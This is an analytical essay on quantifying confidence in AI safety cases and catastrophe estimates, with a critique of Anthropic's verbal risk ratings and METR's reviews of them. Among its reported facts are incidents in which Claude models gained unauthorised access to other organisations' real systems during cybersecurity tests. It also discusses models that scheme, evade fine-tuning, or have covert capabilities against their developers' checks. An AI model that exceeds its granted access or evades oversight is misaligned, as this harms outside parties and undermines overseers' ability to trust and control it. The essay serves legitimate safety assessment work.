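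Barrett and colleagues then asked how sure a developer would have to be of each component to reach 95% overall. If every component has the same doubt, *d*, the sum of doubts gives:

7*d* = 0.05, so *d* = 0.0071 and each component needs 99.29%

If every component has the same probability, *p*, the product rule gives:

*p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* = 0.95^(1/7) = 0.9927, or 99.27%

The rules nearly agree because two small doubts seldom come true together. They separate as the doubts grow:

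| Confidence in each of seven components | Product rule | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | 95% | At least 95% |
| 95% | 70% | At least 65% |
| 90% | 48% | At least 30% |
| 80% | 21% | No guarantee |

A full safety case is much longer, and one with 50 components would need about 99.9% confidence in each. Such high confidence would be hard to justify for claims about the future. For example, one of the seven components in the shorter argument depends on whether executives would switch off a profitable product within a day.

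The calculation also penalises thoroughness. When a developer writes down a previously hidden assumption, it adds a new doubt, so the calculated confidence falls even though the system is no less safe. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors raise the result by hand to allow for this, but Barrett and colleagues point out that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments hard to compare.

### A risk and the argument for it

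A safety case can contain two probabilities. One is part of the claim, as in "the chance of a serious deception incident this year is at most 0.1%". The other is the developer's confidence in the argument for that claim. Barrett and colleagues compare this confidence to the reliability of a weather forecaster whose predictions of sun are right 95% of the time. The 95% would still describe the forecasts' reliability if the forecasts themselves contained probabilities.

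A developer can therefore make a strong claim with less confidence or a weaker claim with more confidence. "The model poses no risk" is much harder to support than "the risk is below 1%". Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to state the probability in the claim where possible, because the developer then has to argue for that figure directly.

Someone deciding on a release needs both numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for combining them:

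overall risk = (confidence in the argument × risk if it is right) + (doubt about the argument × risk if it is wrong)

Suppose the developer is 95% confident in the argument for the 0.1% figure, and thinks that the risk would be 10% if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is:

(0.95 × 0.001) + (0.05 × 0.10) = 0.006

The overall risk is then 0.6%, six times the claimed risk, and most of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The problem is much worse for strict limits, such as the limit of one in ten million per year in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. If a flawed argument would mean a risk of one in a thousand, the developer would need more than 99.99% confidence in the argument to meet that limit.

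### Where the lowest-level probabilities come from

The rules can only combine probabilities that someone has supplied. Barrett and colleagues had no access to human experts, so they used a panel of language models, like those in the studies of AI risk. Fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini played 40 kinds of expert and revised their answers for up to five rounds. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed least, whether those answers were good from the start or were bad and should have been revised.

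The team first tested the panel on 100 forecasting questions with known answers, and it was better calibrated than the forecasters on Metaculus. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the panel gave less extreme probabilities, and cautious answers can be well calibrated without being useful.

The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in the cyber safety case was a real problem. Seven estimates fell between 62% and 73%, although the defeaters ranged from undisclosed attacks to biased evaluators. The eighth defeater, that models scheme and get around their fine-tuning, got 19%. When the team ran the panel ten times, its estimates typically varied by 4 to 7 percentage points.

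Barrett and colleagues value this consistency because other people can reproduce the estimates. But reproducible estimates can still be wrong, and these are also too rough for the task. If the true confidence in each of the seven components were 97% instead of 99.3%, the overall confidence would be 81% instead of 95%. The panel's estimates might vary less near 100%, but nobody has shown that the panel could distinguish 97% from 99.3%.

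### When doubts overlap

Both rules can be too pessimistic when the same problem would cause several steps to fail. Suppose an argument needs three sub-claims, each with a probability of 90%. If they are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.9³, or about 73%.

Now suppose there is an 8% chance that the model recognises tests, which would make all three sub-claims false. If it doesn't, each has a 97.8% chance of being true, independently of the others. Each sub-claim still has a 90% probability overall (0.92 × 0.978), but the chance that all three hold is now:

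0.92 × 0.978³ = 0.86

If the sub-claims could only fail together, overall confidence would be 90%. Likewise, 95% confidence in each of Barrett's seven components would be enough for 95% overall if they always failed together.

When separate arguments support the same conclusion, overlap between their weaknesses has the opposite effect and increases the total doubt, just as it does when two safety methods miss the same dangerous cases. Suppose the developer has two arguments that the model is honest, one from the held-out test and one from inspecting the model's internal workings, and each leaves a 10% doubt. Together they would leave only a 1% doubt if they were independent, but about 5% if there is a 5% chance of a flaw that would ruin both. The developer should therefore look for a second argument with different weaknesses, even if it is less convincing than another version of the first.

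Multiplying doubts can also exaggerate the benefit of a second argument. If the developer was 80% confident in honesty before hearing either argument, and each one alone would raise that to 90%, the two together justify only about 95%. Multiplying the two 10% doubts gives 99% because it counts the developer's initial confidence twice.

In December 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the product rule and the sum of doubts for general use, because both ignore how the sub-claims are related. The next table uses their example of three sub-claims with probabilities of 90%, 85% and 80%.

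| How the sub-claims support the conclusion | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| All must hold, and nobody knows how they are related | At least 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | 61% |
| All must hold, and each makes the next more likely | 76% |
| Any one is enough, but their doubts overlap completely | 90% |
| Any one is enough, and their doubts are independent | 99.7% |

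The same three sub-claim probabilities can give an overall confidence anywhere from 55% to 99.7%, depending on how the assessor thinks the sub-claims are related. That judgment can matter more than the probabilities.

Multiplying confidences together can understate how much confidence an argument supports. Bloomfield and Rushby describe software testing that gives 95% confidence and a separate analysis that gives 90%, for a combined 99.5% if the two methods are independent. They then multiply by 90%, their confidence that the methods are independent, and get 89.5%. This is too low for a best estimate, because testing alone gives 95%. The developer would still have that 95% if the methods overlapped completely, so the best estimate is an average of 99.5% and 95%, weighted 90% to 10%, which is about 99%.

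For the cyber argument, Bloomfield and Rushby think the product rule is correct after all. The developer can't revise the safety case in response to an attack that it hasn't detected, so each stage depends on the one before. If each stage's probability is conditional on the earlier stages succeeding, the product is exactly the probability that all the stages succeed, whether or not they are independent.

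### Carlsmith's six steps to catastrophe

Researchers also multiply the probabilities of individual steps to estimate the chance of a disaster. The best-known example is Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on whether power-seeking AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step assuming that the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Probability |
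|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its situation | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Making it aligned is much harder than making a misaligned version that is still attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This leads to nearly all of humanity permanently losing power | 40% |
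| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report, Carlsmith raised the estimate to over 10% a year later. Modest revisions can produce a change this large, since adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps raises the product from 5% to 12%.

Critics say that long chains like this make the final probability too low, an error the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called the "multiple stage fallacy". People hesitate to give any step 98%, and a few points of unnecessary doubt at each step add up. Six steps at 90% each give only 53%. When estimating a step, people may also forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened. In a world where misaligned AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage, for example, attempts to control it have probably gone badly, which should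 make the next step more likely.

A chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Nate Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, called Carlsmith's 5% estimate much too low. Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95% for the steps in a three-step version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix, which multiply to 77%. He suspected that even this was too low, partly because some disasters wouldn't fit all three steps. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's approach, in which six conditions must all be true, with a later one by Soares, in which any of several conditions could cause a catastrophe.

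*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* also objects that Carlsmith's steps encourage readers to ask how humanity might avoid a catastrophe, rather than how it would reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The second question makes safety look like the outcome that needs many things to go right.

One reply is that multiplying probabilities doesn't have to give a low result. Soares's 77% is also a product, and it is high because he gave each step a high probability. The two men mostly disagree about AI, and comparing their probabilities for each step helps show where. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked the report's reviewers for their own probabilities, on the grounds that even rough ones are better than words like "plausible".

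Estimating the chance of safety instead of catastrophe can also produce a biased answer. Suppose someone thinks that safety requires four things to go right and gives each 70%. The product is 24%, which implies a 76% chance of disaster. This chain may be too pessimistic for the same reasons that Carlsmith's may be too optimistic. Anyone making such an estimate should try both versions. If the same person gets 5% for catastrophe and 24% for safety, the total is 29% when it should be 100%. Some of the probabilities must be wrong, or at least one chain must be missing other routes to its outcome.

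Too much doubt at each step makes a safety case look weaker than it is, which may delay a good model. In an estimate of catastrophe, excessive doubt makes the risk look smaller than it is. A safety case that omits a necessary step will seem stronger than it should.

### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Engineers have proposed more elaborate ways to calculate confidence in a safety argument. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve of them for NASA. They repeated each technique's published example where they could, then changed it to see whether the answer still made sense. They found implausible results for nine techniques. They could not properly test the other three, because two had no example they could repeat and the third's example was unsuitable.

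In one case, a system's safety depended on a complete list of hazards, but when confidence that the list was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%. Other techniques let many strong sub-claims hide a weak one. If 19 hazards each have a 99% chance of being under control and the twentieth has a 10% chance, the average is 95%, while the chance that all twenty are under control is about 8%. The average would be the right figure only if exactly one hazard were going to occur and each were equally likely.

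Averages can also depend on how someone divides the argument. Two sub-claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If an engineer splits the first into ten smaller ones, each at 95%, the average rises to 91% without any new evidence.

Graydon and Holloway also found very little evidence that the techniques work. For most, the only evidence was an example with a plausible answer. One team tested its technique on 31 master's students, but had used the same students' answers to set it up. Another presented its technique to 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that it would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway concluded that such techniques need further validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system is safe enough to put into service.

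Bloomfield and Rushby answer that these problems mostly arise when people use one calculation to check both an argument's logic and its strength. In Assurance 2.0, a reviewer would reject a sub-claim with a 10% probability before calculating anything. Their method also multiplies by confidence in the list of hazards, so if that confidence fell to 0.01%, confidence in safety would fall to almost zero. They also reply that splitting a sub-claim into ten wouldn't leave every part at 95%, because a tenth of a test programme would justify less confidence than the whole.

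This defence deals with the extreme cases but not the moderate ones. If a reviewer accepts one sub-claim at 70% and 19 others at 99%, the average is still almost 98%. The defence also relies on reviewers to notice bad logic, and it doesn't supply the experiments that Graydon and Holloway asked for. In a set of interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 safety case practitioners had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

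### What to show the person who decides

Executives may have little time or technical training. Barrett and colleagues suggest giving them a one-page diagram that rates the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the agreement among reviewers with different interests, and the calculated confidence. A short text should explain the diagram and define terms such as "unacceptable risk". They also recommend stating the chance of harm instead of the chance of safety, because patients are more willing to accept a drug with "a 90% chance of no side effects" than one with a 10% chance of them. They advise developers to test the display on its intended readers, but they didn't test their own.

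In their example, the calculated confidence is low, and they expect executives to ask about it. But neither the diagram nor the total shows which step is responsible. A total of 95% could mean that all seven steps are at 99.3%, or that six are at 99.9% and the seventh is below 96%. In the second case, a developer who could see the individual figures would know exactly which step to work on.

The total is more useful for comparing two versions of an argument. In slides for NCC Group (2024), a security company, Bloomfield wrote that the purpose is to explore trade-offs, not to deliver a verdict. Barrett and colleagues compared the effects of removing two defeaters from the cyber argument. Dispelling the worry that new attacks go unnoticed for weeks would raise the total from 17% to 25%, while dispelling the worry that staff would ignore the shutdown procedure would raise it only to 20%. These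 figures are invented, but the first increase remains larger across a fairly wide range of inputs, so the developer could sensibly work on detection first.

The researcher who designed the training method can use the 58% in the same way. A better-disguised test that raised confidence in the second step from 80% to 95% would raise the total to 69%, while removing all doubt about how people use the model would raise it only to 61%. The developer should see the four probabilities beside the total, with the second marked as the weakest.

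## Risk ratings in AI developers' reports

Each of the four steps in the author's argument had a probability, so anyone could see which was weakest. Anthropic's risk reports also base a conclusion on many claims, but Anthropic mostly rates the claims and the conclusion in words. The company has rated one of the risks repeatedly since October 2025, and METR has reviewed several of the ratings, so the reports are a good test of how much readers can learn from a verbal rating.

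### From "very low" to "low"

In its risk reports, and in the system cards it publishes with new models, Anthropic rates the risk that a misaligned model's own actions contribute to a catastrophe. One example is the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the risk "remains 'low'" in the latest rating, and he tentatively agrees with that rating.

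| Date | Models | Rating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible | Bowman and colleagues |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier | Very low but not negligible | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models | Anthropic |
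| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low | Axios |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low rather than very low | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Low | Mowshowitz |

In April and June, Anthropic kept its rating at "very low" while adding that the risk was higher than before. In August it raised its rating for a model it had already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, still gave Claude Fable 5 a "very low" alignment risk. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of the same model, and three weeks later Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos 5 and Model 2 as "low". Model 2 is somewhat more capable, which could explain part of the change, but in September Anthropic said the new rating reflected "increased uncertainty" after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity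 tests.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic announced three of the cases in July. In August it found the fourth, which had happened in January.

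These incidents could raise the probability that the models are misaligned. They could also leave that probability unchanged but weaken the evidence, since Anthropic's case relies partly on not having seen certain kinds of bad behaviour, and here it had missed something for seven months. Anthropic seems to have been unsure how to interpret the incidents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a critic of the company, Nathan Calvin, who says that Anthropic told Congress they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later walked this back.

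The August report leans towards weaker evidence. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, its argument concludes that the risk is "very low", then raises the rating to "low" because of the increased uncertainty. But weaker evidence can itself make a catastrophe more probable. In the earlier example of Bloomfield and Rushby's formula, 95% confidence in the argument turned a claimed risk of 0.1% into an overall risk of 0.6%, because the risk would be 10% if the argument were wrong. With 99% confidence, the overall risk would have been:

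(0.99 × 0.001) + (0.01 × 0.10) = 0.002

If the incidents lowered Anthropic's confidence in its argument from 99% to 95%, the risk would triple, from 0.2% to 0.6%, even if its estimate of the danger when the argument holds stayed the same. In August, both probably changed, with the loss of confidence causing most of the rise. Intelligence analysts and IPCC authors would report the two separately. Anthropic used one word for both, so a reader can't tell how much of the change would disappear if the company's checks improved.

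After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incidents as serious. That should have restored some of the lost confidence. But the rating was still "low" in November, and the estimated risk could have either halved or doubled since August without changing it.

Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic also retroactively raised its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", after discovering an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to block dangerous requests. Degrees of belief should work this way, since people can learn that an earlier estimate was too low. But anyone who compares ratings over time then needs to know whether the danger grew or Anthropic learned more about it.

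### What the words are worth

Anthropic doesn't seem to have published numbers for "very low" and "low". Mowshowitz praises the August report's definitions of terms such as "misalignment", but knows of no strict definition that separates "very low" from "low" or "medium". He calls the conclusion "kind of vibey". Bowman and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that they had no fixed standard. They chose the name "risk report" to show that they were describing the existing risk, not arguing that it was below a level set in advance.

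Without numbers, even the people who write these documents can mix up the words. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because its summary rated alignment risk as "low" and the main text rated it as "very low". Neither rating came with a number or definition that would have let a reader work out which was the mistake. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees in its summary that the risk is "low", and later that it is "very low", apparently treating them as the same conclusion. Ten months later, the change from one rating to the other was the main news in Anthropic's report.

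Readers can lose track of the ratings for other risks too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that the rating for automated research and development (the risk from AI taking over scientific and technical work) "stays" at "low", but METR's review of the February report gives that rating as "very low". Anthropic may have revised the February report in between, but a reader who sees only the two accounts can't tell whether the risk went up.

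The 2025 pilot report was more informative about evidence. For each pathway to harm, Anthropic (2025) stated how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, its apparent goals and the company's safeguards. It found "strong reassurance" against harms that would need long and reliable work, and less against harms that a single action could cause. These ratings are still in words rather than numbers, but readers can see which kind of evidence to question.

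### The August argument, claim by claim

The misalignment section of the August report starts from a definition. Risk is the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned behaviour after safeguards have done what they can. Anthropic then divides misalignment into three kinds: misalignment it knows about, unknown severe misalignment that is *pervasive* (it would appear across many situations), and unknown severe misalignment that is *context-dependent* (it would appear only in some). For each kind:

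risk = probability that it exists × harm to expect if it does × share of that harm left unmitigated

Mowshowitz points out that this is true by definition, so only the three factors matter. Anthropic rates them as follows in the headings of its report.

| Claim | Rating |
|---|---|
| Models have strong covert capabilities (they can act against the company's checks without detection) | Unlikely |
| Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
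| Unknown severe pervasive misalignment exists | Very unlikely |
| Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment | Low |
| Catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment will be mitigated | Likely |
| Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment will be mitigated | Somewhat likely |
| Risk from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately | Low |

The ratings describe different quantities. "Unlikely" is a probability, while "low" expected harm combines a probability with an amount of harm. "Likely to be mitigated" might mean that safeguards will probably prevent all the harm, or will prevent most of it. The heading is worded as a likelihood, but the formula requires a share of harm.

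Anthropic also came close to concluding that overall risk was "very low", writing that its arguments probably still supported that rating. But it rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and Mowshowitz notes that this alone makes the total at least "low". If Anthropic had given 0.5% for that risk and 0.1% for the total, someone would probably have noticed the contradiction before publication.

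#### Four reasons that add up to "very unlikely"

Anthropic concludes from four lines of evidence, taken together, that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each support a rating of "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of the models' actual training each support a rating of "somewhat unlikely".

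That step is reasonable only if the four lines of evidence are mostly separate. Suppose someone starts at 50%, "unlikely" means that a line of evidence alone would lower this to 30%, and "somewhat unlikely" means 40%. If the four are independent, multiplying their odds gives:

(3/7) × (2/3) × (2/3) × (3/7) = 0.082, or a probability of about 7.5%

If all four depended on the same underlying evidence, the answer would stay at about 30%. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic acknowledges many of its claims would fail if models did have strong covert capabilities, so the overlap could be large. A reader who sees only the words can't tell how much Anthropic allowed for the overlap.

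#### Multiplying two words

To apply the formula to the same claim, a reader has to put numbers on its wording. The table multiplies three interpretations of "very unlikely", the rating for the existence of unknown pervasive misalignment, by an assumed 30% to 50% of the harm remaining after it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The last interpretation is the median answer in Budescu's 2009 experiment from people who saw the IPCC's sentences without numbers. These figures are only an illustration, and nothing suggests that Anthropic had any of them in mind.

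| Interpretation of "very unlikely" | Probability | Share unmitigated | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 203 | 5–20% | 30–50% | 1.5–10% |
| IPCC | 0–10% | 30–50% | 0–5% |
| Typical member of the public | 33% | 30–50% | 10–17% |

An IPCC author could take the product to be practically zero. An American intelligence analyst couldn't go below 1.5%, because the directive sets a floor for "very unlikely". The product still leaves out the expected harm, which no claim heading rates for this kind of misalignment. This unrated factor matters more than the choice of scale. If one case in ten would end in catastrophe, the directive's range becomes 0.15% to 1%, and if one in a thousand would, it becomes 0.0015% to 0.01%.

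Mowshowitz also disputes the second factor. If a model has pervasive misalignment that is still unknown, the company's checks have already failed to find it, so safeguards are less likely to work than usual. Critics of long chains warn about the same mistake, in which people estimate a step without assuming that the earlier steps have happened. If 80% of the harm would get through, the directive's range rises to between 4% and 16%. Anthropic may have allowed for this by writing "somewhat likely" instead of "likely", but no one can check how much it allowed.

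### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's reports at least five times. Each time, it agreed with the risk rating but criticised the case for it.

| Review | Subject | Anthropic's rating | METR's view of the rating | METR's main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 | Very low | Agrees | Three significant problems, none changing the conclusion |
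| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Agrees | Several supporting claims are weak |
| May 2026 | Automated research, February report | Very low | Agrees | The evidence is inadequate |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | Low | Agrees | Doubts about the method |
| November 2026 | Automated research, August report | Low | Agrees | Models may have crossed a warning threshold |

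In its 2025 review of Anthropic's major claims, METR judged separately whether Anthropic had explained the evidence for each claim clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems. After both sides made revisions, 3 significant and 9 minor problems remained. METR also asked Anthropic to say which evidence was critical, so that readers would know which findings would overturn the conclusion.

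The May review is the clearest case of a reviewer accepting a rating but rejecting the argument for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Anthropic proposed changes, but METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still finds that the report doesn't adequately support its conclusion.

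A reviewer can reject the argument for a rating and still agree with the rating. Suppose the training method's author says 70% and cites a benchmark result that turns out to depend on a scoring error. A colleague could reject the result and still say 70%, because two other teams have made the method work. But much of METR's extra evidence became available only after Anthropic had released the model. A developer deciding whether to release its next model won't have such evidence yet, so it will need the kind of argument that METR found inadequate. A correct rating for the last model therefore does little to show that the next rating will be correct.

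In March, METR (2026) had similarly said that it would be less confident if Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't been in public use for weeks without major incidents. A few weeks without an incident are weak evidence about rare events. If serious incidents happened once a year on average, five weeks would pass without one about 91% of the time. And "no major incidents" could only mean that nobody had found any. One of the four cases that Anthropic later described had already happened in January, during testing of an early version of the same model. METR's statement was still accurate, because it was about public use.

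The five agreements also sound stronger than they are, because METR used the same undefined words as Anthropic. If Anthropic believed a risk was 0.01% and METR believed it was 1%, both could write "very low" despite the hundredfold difference. Kent's board made the same mistake when it approved "serious possibility".

#### A disagreement about a number

For automated research, Anthropic has a numerical threshold as well as a verbal rating. If AI doubles the pace of AI progress compared with the pace before AI helped, the company treats that as an early warning. Because the threshold is numerical, METR could dispute whether the models had crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz reports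 that METR, in an assessment published the same day, estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence the reviewers saw had several plausible interpretations. An estimate between "about 1.9" and "possibly 3" was still enough to show that the threshold was in doubt. If Anthropic had promised only to act when acceleration became "substantial", the two organisations could have held the views they do now without ever finding out that they disagreed.

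A company can still change a numerical threshold. Anthropic updated this one in the August report, and Mowshowitz expects developers to rewrite thresholds when models cross them without apparent harm. But outsiders can at least compare the old threshold with the new one.

Readers outside these companies depend heavily on the reviewers' wording because they can't see the evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. A headline in Mowshowitz sums up the review as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. For the November assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it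 could help competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, and a number would have been most useful there because the public had to take the judgment on trust.

### Levels at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have mainly rated what their models can do rather than how likely a catastrophe is. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into "High", which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical", which could open new ones. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" at which, without further safeguards, a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

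OpenAI's capability levels are easy to confuse with Anthropic's risk ratings. A model with "High" capability in biology could pose a "low" risk if its safeguards work, so both ratings can be correct for the same model. OpenAI at least gives figures for the size of the harm, but its capability levels don't show how probable that harm is or how much of the risk the safeguards remove.

Capability levels can also combine a judgment with doubt about that judgment, as Anthropic's "low" did in August. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in 2025, it treated the system as "High" in biology as a precaution, but said it had no definitive evidence that the system met the definition. Someone who sees only "High" might think OpenAI had shown that it did. Google DeepMind has a separate category for such cases. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the critical level for cyberattacks but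 had passed an early-warning threshold below it. This expresses doubt better, because readers can see that the company is worried but hasn't concluded that the model is dangerous.

### Should the ratings have numbers?

Anthropic has a fair reason for using words: it has no good data from which to calculate a probability, such as a record of how often catastrophes occurred among many companies using models like Mythos 5. On automated research, it writes that the probabilities are "difficult to assess" and that its staff have no consensus on a specific likelihood. If one employee puts the probability at 0.01% and another at 5%, an average could suggest an agreement that doesn't exist.

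People could also misuse a number. A newspaper might report a "0.6% chance of catastrophe" without defining catastrophe or giving the period the estimate covers, and a regulator might treat the figure as a measurement. A company that expects such headlines has a reason to lower its estimate, but it has the same reason to choose a milder word, which is harder to challenge than a low number.

A lack of data is a better reason to give a wide range than to give no numbers. If staff estimates run from 0.01% to 5%, publishing that range would show the public how much staff disagree, which a rating of "low" would not. In these reports, Anthropic also weighs the risks against the benefits of its work, which requires some idea of how large the risks are, even if nobody writes it down.

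Verbal ratings are least useful when someone has to compare a risk with a limit. In 2024, *Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggested that companies tie their safety levels to numerical limits, drawing on a range from 0.01% to 0.00000001% per year. Many people would call every figure in that range "very low", although the highest is a million times the lowest. A regulator who set a limit in the middle of the range could not tell from Anthropic's rating whether the company had met it.

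Anthropic could keep its verbal ratings and add a probability, the range of staff estimates, the reason for any change, and the evidence that would lower the figure. With the invented figures from the earlier calculation, the August rating might have read: "Low, about 0.6%, with staff estimates from 0.05% to 4%. Before the incidents we would have said 0.2%. Most of the increase comes from doubt about whether our checks would have found a serious problem, and we will lower the figure if outside testers can't get a serious problem past those checks."
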